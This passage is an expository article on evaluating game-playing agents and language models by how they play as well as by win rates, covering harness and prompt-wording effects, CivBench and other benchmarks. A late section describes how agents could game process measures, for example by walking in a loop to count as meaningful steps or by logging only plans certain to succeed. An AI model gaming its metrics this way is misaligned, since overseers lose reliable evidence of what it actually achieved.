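| Counts of social actions | 0.236 |
| Gamalyzer, any two moves can match | 0.287 |
| Distance between final states | 0.592 |

One step on the designer's scale is about 0.15, so the top three measures are nearly tied. The two sets of counts ignore order, which suggests that what players did mattered much more to the designer than when they did it. This surprised the designer. How moves were described made more difference to Gamalyzer's error than the choice between Gamalyzer and simple counting.

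The distance between final states did worst by far, underestimating the differences by about half the scale on average. This makes sense because players can reach similar endings in different ways. The evidence comes from one designer and one level of one game, and the researchers tuned the measures' settings on the same ratings, so the errors would probably be larger elsewhere.

Comparing agents' goals is another way to describe their differences in terms closer to how people understand play. In *Personas versus Clones for Player Decision Modeling*, Holmgård, Liapis and colleagues recorded 38 people playing ten levels of MiniDungeons, a small game with monsters, potions and treasure. They then compared artificial agents with these players in two ways.

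- The action agreement ratio puts the agent in every position from a person's game and counts how often it chooses the same next move.
- The tactical agreement ratio starts the agent only where the person has just reached something important, such as a potion. It lets the agent play on and checks whether the next thing it reaches is the one the person reached next.

Suppose a treasure is three squares to the right and three squares up. A person goes right and then up, while an agent prefers to go up first. The agent disagrees with the person's first three moves and agrees with the last three, so action agreement is 50 per cent. Tactical agreement is 100 per cent because both go for the treasure.

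| Agent | Same move | Same aim |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues a goal chosen by a designer | 75% | 62% |
| Copies a player's games on nine other levels | 77% | 66% |
| Copies the one game used in the test | 81% | 61% |

The agents that copied a single game were the best at matching the player's moves, but they matched the player's aims less closely than the agents that had learned from nine other levels. Matching more moves doesn't guarantee a closer match in aims. Both kinds of agent were trained to match moves, so training them to match aims might have given a different result. Holmgård and colleagues also caution against comparing the ratios for moves and aims directly, because a level's layout affects the move ratio more.

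The tactical ratio could show whether A and B use different lanes to reach the same target or have different goals.

### Other explanations for the same difference

A difference in the recordings may come from something other than the agents' preferences. The main alternatives each have a fairly simple control.

| Possible cause | How it creates a difference | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's reactions | Replies to an early move push the agents into different areas | Add an opponent that follows a fixed script |
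| Game length | One agent wins sooner, so openings make up more of its play | Compare only the first few decisions of every game |
| Random tie-breaking | Several actions are equally good, and the agents' software picks among them differently | Shuffle the order of the actions and rerun |
| Sampling settings | One agent samples its actions and the other takes the most likely one | Use the same settings, or compare probabilities |
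| Prompt wording | The description of the game favours some actions | Run both models with several equivalent wordings |
| Software around a language model | It changes what the model sees or can do | Run every model with every version of the software |

The effect of wording can be much larger than the difference between two models. *Same Game, Different Story* reanalyses an earlier experiment by Lorè and Heydari, who described the same games to language models as either a business meeting or a conversation between friends. These are the rates of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

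| Model | Business meeting | Friends |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99% |
| LLaMa-2 | 3% | 91% |

GPT-4's and LLaMa-2's cooperation rates are within 8 points of each other under either description. If an evaluator gave one model the business version and the other the friendly version, their rates would differ by more than 90 points. GPT-3.5 cooperates more than GPT-4 in the business version and much less in the friendly one, so which model cooperates more depends on the wording. The models are old and the reanalysis read the rates off published charts, but small reading errors would not account for gaps this large.

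Several studies found similar effects with smaller changes. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), spelling out the payoffs of two games made 14 models choose the self-interested equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often on average and the option with the best total outcome 10.6 points less often. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that rescaling the payoffs of a repeated game changed how often five models cooperated and the sequences of actions they took. Rescaling doesn't alter which choice is better, so an agent that followed only the incentives would have played the same way.

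*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compares three equivalent descriptions of a bluffing game and finds that the choice of description has large effects, which differ between models. With ten games per condition, the results can suggest only the direction of these effects. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) finds that a model could strongly favour a pre-filled answer under one wording and almost never choose it after a trivial rephrasing, and concludes that this tendency is a property of the prompt and model together. An evaluator should therefore attribute a difference to the models only if it holds across several wordings.

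### The software around a language model

A language model plays a game through a harness, the software that shows it the game state, gives it tools and memory, and carries out its actions. In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models play ten strategy board games with different harnesses. GPT-5.6-Sol finished ahead of 75.4 per cent of its opponents with the Codex harness and 75.6 per cent with OpenCode. In individual games, however, the gap ranged from 21 percentage points in favour of OpenCode to 29 in favour of Codex.

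Even gaps this large could be due to chance, because each version played each game only 12 times. The uncertainty in the average gap implies a standard error of about 14 points for the gap in a single game. Qwen3.8-Max varied more. With the Qwen Code harness instead of OpenCode, it did 33 points worse in Ark Nova and 42 points better in The Castles of Burgundy, and these differences are harder to attribute to chance.

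The same paper has a good design for separating the model's effects from the harness's. It pairs each of two models with each of two harnesses and runs all four combinations from the same starting position, in the same seat and against the same opponents. An evaluator can do the same when A and B differ in both model and harness. If a difference in play stays with the model when the harnesses are swapped, the evaluator can attribute it to the model.

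Evidence from outside games suggests that harnesses can change behaviour without changing results much. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a programming benchmark, the harness explained only 0.3 per cent of the variation in whether a run solved its task. Yet Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens (pieces of text) per solved task with one harness and 1.3 million with another. Some behaviour persisted across harnesses. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 spent at least 30 per cent of their time on testing, building and checking code with every harness, while a third model, Inkling, spent 42 to 51 per cent of its time reading and searching.

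Yi and Song (2027), in *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents*, asked one model to predict how programming tasks would unfold under different harnesses and what it would do next. In 32 to 60 per cent of comparisons, depending on the harness, the model recommended a different broad category of action than it did with a plain harness. It made these recommendations in imagined continuations, so the effect on real actions could be smaller or larger.

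Training can also make a model depend on one harness. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, Mu and Shen (2026) trained a model on small web tasks and then reversed the order of the fields in its observations. The best decisions stayed the same, but the model's success rate fell from 85.0 to 19.2 per cent. Comparing two models in the same harness can therefore be unfair if one of them trained with it. Testing each model with both harnesses would reveal this.

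### Changing the game

We can use an explanation to predict what will happen if the game changes. If A depends on the left side of the map, blocking that side should lower A's win rate more than B's. We could test this by blocking it and having each agent play another 1,000 games.

| Agent | Original win rate | Win rate with left blocked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52.0% | 41.0% | −11.0 points |
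| B | 51.2% | 50.0% | −1.2 points |

A's win rate falls 9.8 percentage points more than B's. The standard error of this difference is √(4 × 0.25 / 1000), or about 3.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The original win rates were nearly the same, but A is the worse choice for anyone who expects the left side to close. If both changes had been close to zero, the lane preference would not matter for this choice.

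As with the bins and the margin, the evaluator should choose the change and write down the prediction before running the games.

### The Pong case

In the video game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents trained to make decisions through readable steps, such as calculating the distance between two objects. In one position, the agent based its decision on the vertical distance between its paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball.

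An agent can judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle because the paddle follows the ball with a short delay, so the correlation between their heights is above 99 per cent. The paddle may also be more reliable to track than the ball, which flickers on the screen.

To test the explanation, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The scores of both the readable agents and ordinary neural-network agents fell to the level of random play. Maps of which parts of the screen mattered to the neural networks had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. When the researchers removed the opponent from the readable agents' inputs and retrained them, the new agents could play whether or not the opponent was visible. The explanation is unusually convincing because it predicted both the failure and the fix.

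In a follow-up, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) kept the opponent visible but stopped its paddle whenever the ball was moving towards the agent. They did this by overwriting the paddle's position in the game's memory. The table gives the agent's points minus the opponent's, which can range from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Original Pong | Opponent stops |
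|---|---|---|
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing badly. IMPALA had one of the lowest scores in the original game but was the only agent that still won after the change.

A lower score after a change could mean that the game became harder, so the researchers focused on changes that should make games easier or about as hard as before, and checked them with human players. People did better on the altered version in 13 of the study's 15 games, including Pong. They always played the altered version last, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but the stopped paddle probably didn't make Pong much harder.

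A large drop does not prove that an agent relied on a particular cue, because an unfamiliar screen may make a neural network play worse for other reasons. In Pong, the readable decisions and the retraining also support the explanation.

### Two examples from robot control

Cherep and colleagues cite two earlier robot-control cases in which similar returns hid important differences, but the findings in the original papers are more mixed than a short summary suggests.

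In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) restricted simulated robots to applying full force in one direction or the other. The restricted controllers generally earned about the same returns as ordinary ones that could use any force in between.

Full force is often best in these benchmarks because most of them don't penalise effort. Suppose an action a between −1 and 1 adds k × a to the future reward. The best action is 1 if k is positive and −1 if k is negative, however small k is. With an effort penalty of a², the agent should instead maximise k × a − a², and the best action is k / 2 (as long as this is between −1 and 1). For k = 0.6, the penalty lowers the best action from 1 to 0.3.

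The ordinary controllers also learned to use full force much of the time, so the two kinds of controller behaved more alike than their designs suggest. They coped equally well with simulated sensor noise, delays and lost signals. The difference between them matters on real machines, where constantly switching between extremes wastes energy and wears out parts. A test that changed only the sensors would have missed the difference. When effort was penalized, the ordinary controller earned more reward in a task where the robot swings up a pendulum.

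The other case is the simple walking controller that ignores its sensors. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, made each joint follow a repeating wave:

position = a × sin(θ(t) + φ) + b

Here a, φ and b set the size, timing and centre of the movement, and θ(t) advances at one speed while the foot swings and at another while it pushes. The controller has about a dozen adjustable numbers. On five simulated tasks, it performed about as well as PPO but worse than SAC, a stronger learning algorithm.

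The simple controller kept working under sensor noise, but random pushes degraded its performance because it cannot detect and correct for them. Noise in a single sensor hurt SAC more than PPO. SAC learned to ignore that sensor when trained with noise in it, so the weakness was avoidable.

They also trained controllers in simulation and ran them on a real four-legged robot.

| Controller | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
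|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Simple waves | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that worked in the simulation but not on the robot. The better controller therefore depends on whether the user expects faulty sensors, pushes or a move to real hardware. An evaluator has to choose changes similar to those expected in the intended use.

### What recordings cannot show

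Recorded games don't show what agents would do in states that neither reached. Suppose a copy of A plays exactly like A while the left side of the map is open. When we block the left side, A goes through the centre, but the copy stands still for the rest of the game. If the left side is open in every recorded game, the true distance between A and its copy is zero on every process measure.

Similarly, in Pong, an agent that watches the ball and one that watches the opponent's paddle could play almost identically in the original game but completely differently when the opponent's paddle stops moving.

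Recording more games doesn't solve this. If a certain kind of state never appears in 1,000 games, we can be 95 per cent confident that it appears in less than about 0.3 per cent of games (3 / 1,000) under the same conditions. If the rules or the opponent change, it could appear in every game. Testing both agents in altered games or from the same unusual states helps, but covers only the situations that someone thought to test.

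A large distance can also be unimportant. If the map is symmetrical, playing on the left may be no different from playing on the right. Swapping "left" and "right" in B's log gives B the same visitation distribution as A, so the state distance falls from 0.30 to 0. The action distance stays at 0.24 because the swap does not change how the agents act in the centre and the base.

We can check whether the choice of side matters by flipping the map before B receives it and flipping B's actions back before the game carries them out. B will then play mostly on the left. If its win rate stays within the chosen margin, the side makes no important difference against that opponent. It could still matter in a team game, where a partner might expect B to cover the right.

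## What process measures add to game benchmarks

Most game benchmarks rank agents by wins or scores. Several from 2026 also analyse how language models play, and their researchers argue that outcomes alone hide important differences. The strength of that argument depends on how precisely the games measure win rates. If an equivalence test has shown that two agents win about equally often, differences in their play are different ways of reaching the same result. If there were too few games to tell the agents apart, one may simply be stronger, and the difference in play may be part of the reason. Stronger models have since replaced the ones in these studies, so the study designs matter more here than the scores.

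### Two benchmarks called CivBench

Two research groups each published a benchmark called *CivBench* in 2026, one in April using Civilization V and the other in September using Civilization VI. In both games, players build civilisations over hundreds of turns and can win in several ways, such as by conquest or scientific progress.

The Civilization V *CivBench* tested seven language models in 307 games. Each game had eight players, including at least two run by the game's built-in AI. The language models set the overall strategy, and the built-in AI moved their units. Knowing who won such a game gives little information about the other seven players, so the researchers estimated every player's chance of winning on every turn:

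1. They recorded 23 features of each player's position, such as technologies, cities and votes, relative to the other players.
2. They trained a neural network to predict the eventual winner from these features and tested it on games it had not seen.
3. They averaged each player's estimated chances over the game, with more weight on later turns, and compared the result with the strongest player's.
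4. They fitted Elo-style ratings to these standings, with the built-in AI's strategy module at 1,500.

Given one turn from an eventual winner and one from a loser, the network gave the winner a higher chance of winning 86.5 per cent of the time. The game's own score ranked the winner higher 82.5 per cent of the time, but it was a poor guide when the winner won by means other than conquest.

Four of the 14 combinations of model and setup showed "no significant difference" from the built-in AI. Two of these were Sonnet 4.5 with the standard game report, at 1,497 points, and MiniMax M2.5 with a second model summarising the game for it, at 1,491. The study did not test for equivalence, but its p-values imply standard errors of about 20 points for Sonnet and 10 for MiniMax. The 90 per cent intervals for the differences from the built-in AI would run from about −36 to +30 for Sonnet and from −25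 to +7 for MiniMax. Both would have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 50 points, which corresponds to about a 7-percentage-point change in the chance of finishing ahead. This is fairly good evidence of similar strength, although it is based on estimated standings, not wins.

The two models pursued different types of victory. Sonnet spent 65 per cent of its time aiming for a science victory, while MiniMax split most of its time between culture (36 to 42 per cent, depending on the setup) and conquest (33 per cent). Language models mostly changed their target two to six times per game, while the built-in AI changed its target about 20 times.

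The researchers also made a rough check that these profiles are more than noise by comparing how often each model switched from one target to another under the two setups. These switching patterns had an average correlation of 0.76 for the same model and 0.07 for different models. However, the setup also affected behaviour. With summaries, DeepSeek V3.2's share of time on diplomacy rose from 27 to 47 per cent, so the profiles describe a model together with its software.

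The Civilization VI *CivBench* is much smaller, with 23 games that each pit one language model against the built-in AI. The models won three of them. A test found no significant difference in win rate between models (p = 0.530), but there are too few games to conclude that the models win equally often. Claude Opus 4.6 won two of its eight games, so its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 59 per cent. GPT-5.4 won none of its eight, so its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 32 per cent. With win rates around 13 per cent, showing that two models are within 10 percentage points of each other would take about 190 games per model. At the study's cost of $31 to $229 per game, that is roughly $6,000 to $44,000 per model.

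The researchers present their behavioural profiles as descriptive only. One measure is how often a model checks every player's progress towards victory. Models see only the information they ask for, and their instructions advised them to check every 20 turns, but they checked every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed a rival's threat at least 20 turns before the end, but in eight of them the model didn't check during the last 20 turns.

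The other measure is how often models carry out their own plans. The models kept a diary, from which another language model extracted commitments such as "found second city" and judged whether the player carried them out within ten turns. The score is

(commitments carried out + ½ × commitments partly carried out) / all commitments

| Model | Games | Wins | Defeats with no late check | Commitments carried out |
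|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 3 of 6 | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 0 | 4 of 8 | 63.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 | not scored |

The commitment scores come from only 142 commitments in 13 games. Their confidence intervals overlap, even though the calculation treats commitments from the same game as independent. The measure also can't distinguish a model that forgets its plan from one that sensibly changes it.

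The process measures did little better than wins at separating the models. Of 13 candidate measures, the share of the map explored by turn 100 did best (p = 0.0065), followed by the share explored by turn 50 (p = 0.011). Neither result is significant after correcting for 13 tests, whether by Bonferroni (threshold 0.0038) or Benjamini-Hochberg. The researchers correctly call the better result exploratory. The logs do show that all the models rarely check on their rivals.

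### When almost nobody wins

*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) studied how people and language agents change as they repeat a game. The games were Four in a Row, a small version of Othello, and CircleCat, in which the player places walls to stop a cat from reaching the edge of the board. The 32 people left after exclusions each played at least 11 games of one type. Four language agents, which keep notes between games, played 128 games of each type.

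Wins revealed almost nothing about learning. This table gives the median person's win rate and the range for the four agents.

| Game | People, first 10 games | People, last 10 games | Agents, games 1–10 | Agents, games 66–75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four in a Row | 0% | 10% | 0–10% | 0% |
| Othello | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CircleCat | 20% | 20% | 0–10% | 0% |

These numbers don't show that the players were equally good or that the agents failed to improve. A player that wins none of ten games could still have a true win rate of up to about 26 per cent. The games were also so hard that a player could improve a lot and still lose. Playing more games would help, but playing against easier opponents would probably help more.

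To look for learning in the moves, the researchers defined a greedy move for each game, one that looks good immediately but is often bad. In Othello, this is the move that flips the most discs. They scored all legal moves with a search program and called a position a trap if the best move scored well above the greedy one. A player avoids the trap by choosing any move that scores higher than the greedy move. For example, if three moves flip five, three and one discs and score −10, 2 and −12, the first is the greedy move and only the second avoids the trap.

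People's typical performance on these measures improved early on, and most people also got better at game-specific skills.

| Game | Skill | People who improved |
|---|---|---|
| Four in a Row | Choosing the move a solver rates best | 12 of 12 |
| Four in a Row | Opening near the centre | 12 of 12 |
| Othello | Choosing the best move in critical positions | 10 of 11 |
| Othello | Having more moves available than the opponent | 7 of 11 |
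| CircleCat | Lengthening the cat's escape route | 9 of 9 |
| CircleCat | Reducing the exits the cat can reach | 9 of 9 |

If each person were equally likely to get better or worse, all 12 would improve in one experiment out of 4,096, but at least 7 of 11 would improve in 27 per cent of experiments. The evidence for learning is therefore strong for most of these skills, but not for the number of available moves in Othello. The agents sometimes improved and then got worse again.

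This study makes a good case for process measures because many moves in a lost game can still show skill. It shows that analyzing moves can detect learning earlier than counting wins, but it does not show that players with equal win rates play differently.

### Five attempts per level

GVGAI-LLM, the arcade-game benchmark by Li and colleagues, gives each language model five attempts at each of 30 levels. The researchers compared pairs of models on single levels and found no significant differences in 697 tests after correcting for multiple comparisons.

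The design made this almost inevitable. The largest possible gap, five wins against none, has a p-value of 0.008. With 697 tests, that p-value would be significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure only if at least 111 pairs differed this much. The researchers acknowledge that this reflects low statistical power. Pooling the five levels of a game gives 25 attempts and shows clear differences. In Escape, for instance, Gemini-3-flash won 96 per cent of attempts and two Llama models won none.

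The paper is less careful when it tests whether showing models their recent moves affects how often they win. None of the 55 single-level tests was significant, and the paper concludes that any apparent differences should be treated as noise. But on the game Aliens, Llama-3.2-90b won none of 25 attempts without the move history and 13 of 25 with it. If the attempts were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 3 times in 100,000. Correcting for all 36 combinations of model and game raises this only to about 1 in 1,000, so the history almost certainly helped in this case.

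The benchmark also records the share of steps that have a visible effect, the number of steps and the distance travelled. Over 2,250 attempts, the correlations between these measures and winning were 0.21, −0.28 and −0.18. The strongest accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in winning. Li and colleagues take the low correlations as evidence that each measure adds something new. This is true in a weak sense, but a random number would also have a low correlation with winning. To show that a measure adds useful information, we would need evidence that it is consistent for the same agent or predicts something we care about in new games.

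### Adjusting for success rates

*Agent Behavior Maps*, published by Fujikawa and colleagues in October 2026, compares 100 language models by the probabilities they assign to the same 10,388 recorded actions. Models that assign similar probabilities appear close together on a map, and they don't have to play new games to be placed on it.

Models close to each other on the map also act alike in ALFWorld's household tasks, and the similarity is not limited to their whole action sequences. This table shows, in standard deviations, how much more similar a model was to its five nearest neighbours than to the other models.

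| What they compared | Neighbours by success rate | Neighbours on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of action types | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Whole action sequences | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Pairs of consecutive actions | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| First action | 0.41 | 0.61 |

All four differences between the columns are significant. In the other three environments, the two kinds of neighbours were about equally alike on most measures.

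The models' success rates varied widely, and there were enough outcomes to tell them apart, so the researchers adjusted for success rate. They used each pair's success rates and sizes to predict how differently the two models would act, then examined the differences this prediction didn't explain. In ALFWorld, neighbours on the map were still more alike than other pairs, by 0.61 standard deviations for whole sequences. In the other environments, the effect was weak and sometimes disappeared.

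This adjustment is useful with 100 models but weaker than matching. Each success rate comes from 50 tasks and has a standard error of up to 7 points, so adjusting for the measured rate doesn't fully remove the influence of the true rate. Some of the remaining similarity may reflect how capable the models are.

### The case for scoring only outcomes

None of these five studies tested whether the agents' outcomes were equivalent, so better outcome data might have revealed the same differences. Someone who prefers to score only outcomes could therefore fairly say that the studies haven't shown what outcome scores miss.

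Winning is the stated goal of the game, so a benchmark of strength should rate two agents equally if they win equally often. Chess tournaments, for example, give no points for style. But people who use benchmarks usually want to know what will happen outside the test. Agents A and B from the running example have similar win rates, but blocking the left side of the map lowers A's win rate by 11 points and B's by about 1.

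A defender of outcome scoring can correctly reply that this is also a difference in win rates, which appeared once someone ran the right games. Process measures therefore don't replace outcomes as evidence that a difference matters, but they help in choosing which games to run. There are endless ways to change a game, and nobody would have a particular reason to block the left without knowing that A depends on it.

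Benchmark designers can also learn about agents' weaknesses by scoring outcomes in smaller games. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) argue in *RTSGAMEBENCH* that the result of a full strategy game is hard to attribute to any one skill. They add five short games with their own goals, each emphasising one skill, such as managing resources or working with an ally. Human raters agreed that each game demanded its intended skill the most, though all the games required other skills too. This approach is simple to score, but the results cover only the skills the designers thought to test and don't show what an agent did wrong when it lost.

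Process measures are arguably easier to dispute than outcomes, because they depend on what the designer decides to count. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores language models on their behaviour, reasoning and communication in 24 games that mix cooperation and competition. In the hardest games, Grok-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale have similar scores for behaviour (79 and 78) but very different ones for reasoning (79 and 94) and communication (77 and 58). The behaviour scores come from fixed rules, but the reasoning scores come from Claude Opus 4.5, which is also one of the models compared. Another judge might score the reasoning differently.

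Language-model judges can even give different assessments of the same game record. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied 499 attempts by programming agents to find the files relevant to a problem. The individual steps that judges blamed shifted systematically when the judges could also see what happened later. The researchers conclude that such judgements often reflect how relevant a step looks, not whether it caused the result.

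Outcomes also depend on the designer, who chooses the opponents, the maps and the time limit. Games that are too hard can push every win rate close to zero. Still, two people with the same log will nearly always agree on who won, while they may disagree about which bins to use or what counts as good reasoning. The objection that process measures depend on the designer is much weaker for simple counts, because it is as easy to check that A made 4,000 of its 10,000 decisions on the left as it is to check its 520 wins.

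The strongest objection is that people can game process measures once doing well on them is rewarded. GVGAI-LLM counts a step as meaningful if it visibly changes the game, excluding moves that cancel each other out within four steps. An agent that kept walking a loop of six squares would satisfy this rule while achieving nothing. In the Civilization VI benchmark, a model could check its rivals' progress every turn and ignore the result, or write down only plans it was certain to carry out.

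Agents can also exploit outcome measures, as the Pong agents did by following the opponent's paddle. But an agent that exploits a weak opponent has still won that game, and a better opponent will expose the weakness in its play. An agent that walks in circles to raise its score on a process measure hasn't achieved anything a user wants. It makes sense to keep process measures out of the benchmark's score and training rewards, so that there is less reason to game them.

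### Description, diagnosis and ranking

The objections apply with different force depending on whether a benchmark uses process measures to describe agents, diagnose their failures or rank them.

Describing how agents play requires the least evidence because it doesn't imply that one agent is better. To say that Sonnet aims for science and MiniMax for culture and conquest, the evaluator only has to show that the difference is larger than the variation within one agent's play and doesn't come from the test conditions. The Civilization V study partly does this by comparing each model with itself under another setup. Such descriptions help people choose a training partner, prepare to play against an agent or decide what to test next.

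Recordings alone are rarely enough to support a claim about why an agent lost. Failing to check on rivals is a plausible reason for losing at Civilization VI, but in 12 of the 20 defeats the model did check during the last 20 turns. The researchers don't claim that more checking would have helped. A direct test would be to show a model information about its rivals automatically every 20 turns and see whether it wins more often.

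The Civilization V results have a similar problem. MiniMax usually pursued culture but had its highest rating in the 15 games where it mainly pursued diplomacy. It may be choosing the wrong strategy, or it may turn to diplomacy only when it is already well placed to win that way, in which case pursuing diplomacy more often wouldn't help.

Some errors are clear from the log. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that dropped a piece in Four in a Row and claimed that this completed a line of four. There was no such line, and the game continued. The agent had plainly misjudged where the piece would land or what was already on the board. In Othello, another agent wrote that it needed to keep moves available, then ran out of legal moves twice in the same game. It did the same in the next game, after adding to its notes. These cases show where the agents went wrong, but not how often such errors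 decide games.

Ranking agents is the least justified use of process measures because it assumes that more of the measured behaviour is better, which is often false. Advancing more often from the base doesn't make B better than A, and Xie and colleagues say that higher scores on their own measures are not always better. In the Civilization VI study, ranking the three scored models by how often they carried out their plans would put Claude last, although it won the most games.

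Combining process measures with wins also raises the problem of how to weight them. The overall score in GVGAI-LLM is the unweighted average of four numbers between 0 and 1. Here is that score for two invented agents.

| Agent | Meaningful steps | Shortness of games | Reward | Win rate | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy loser | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Slow winner | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.43 |

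The agent that never wins ranks higher. It even benefits from losing quickly, because the score rewards short games regardless of the result. Equal weights make a step that changes something on the screen count as much as winning, although Li and colleagues chose them to avoid favouring any one behaviour.

Process measures can reasonably contribute to a ranking when independent evidence links them to winning. In Four in a Row, a solver can calculate which moves preserve a win, so counting good moves is a fair way to compare players who lose nearly every game. The Civilization V ratings are also linked to winning, because the researchers tested their estimates against the real winners.

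Even then, errors in the estimates affect the ranking. In 146 of 551 games, the player with the strongest estimates over the whole game was not the winner, and the researchers had to correct the standings. Removing this correction left the top ten places unchanged. The estimates were also somewhat less accurate when the network trained on games with language models and predicted games without them, or the reverse. Ratings like these are a good temporary substitute for win rates when games are expensive, but actual wins should take precedence once there are enough of them.

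### What a benchmark should publish

Full logs are the most valuable thing to publish because they let other researchers try different bins and measures. The Civilization VI benchmark provides its logs and analysis code, so anyone can recalculate its results without buying the game. The Civilization V researchers plan to release 777 megabytes of per-turn and per-game statistics, and to share the full 644 gigabytes of records on request. This compromise is reasonable when logs are very large, as long as the smaller files contain the states and actions needed to recalculate the main measures.

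Benchmark researchers should also publish the code that assigns states to bins and the date they finalized it. If a language model labels any of the data, they should include its exact instructions and a sample of labels that people have checked. For the diary measure in the Civilization VI study, one of the researchers independently labelled 100 commitments and agreed with the language model on 92.

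Every distance between agents needs a noise floor, which is the distance between two sets of games played by the same agent. This is the most common omission in these studies and often the easiest to fix, because an agent's existing games can be split into random halves. But Agent Behavior Maps has only one attempt per task, so it would need to run at least some of the models again on the same tasks.

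Win rates should come with the number of games and a breakdown by opponent, map and seat. The Civilization V study lists the number of games played with each combination of models, which ranges from 2 to 93. Such a list helps readers see which ratings depend on only a few opponents. Researchers who want to say that two agents are equally strong should state their margin and the result of an equivalence test. Otherwise, they should say that the data can't separate the agents.

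The process report belongs beside the score, not inside it. For A and B, it could be this short.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Games | 1,000 per agent against one fixed opponent |
| Win rates | A 52.0%, B 51.2% |
| 90% interval for the difference | −2.9 to +4.5 points, equivalent within 5 points |
| Bins | Four map areas, all shared, covering every decision |
| Difference in areas visited | 0.30 (noise floor 0.01 to 0.03) |
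| Difference in actions within areas | 0.24 (noise floor about 0.01) |
| Largest differences | A is on the left four times as often, and B advances from the base four times as often |
| Win rates with the left blocked | A 41.0%, B 50.0% |

The first three rows are enough to rank the agents, but choosing between them for a map where the left side might close would also require the last row.
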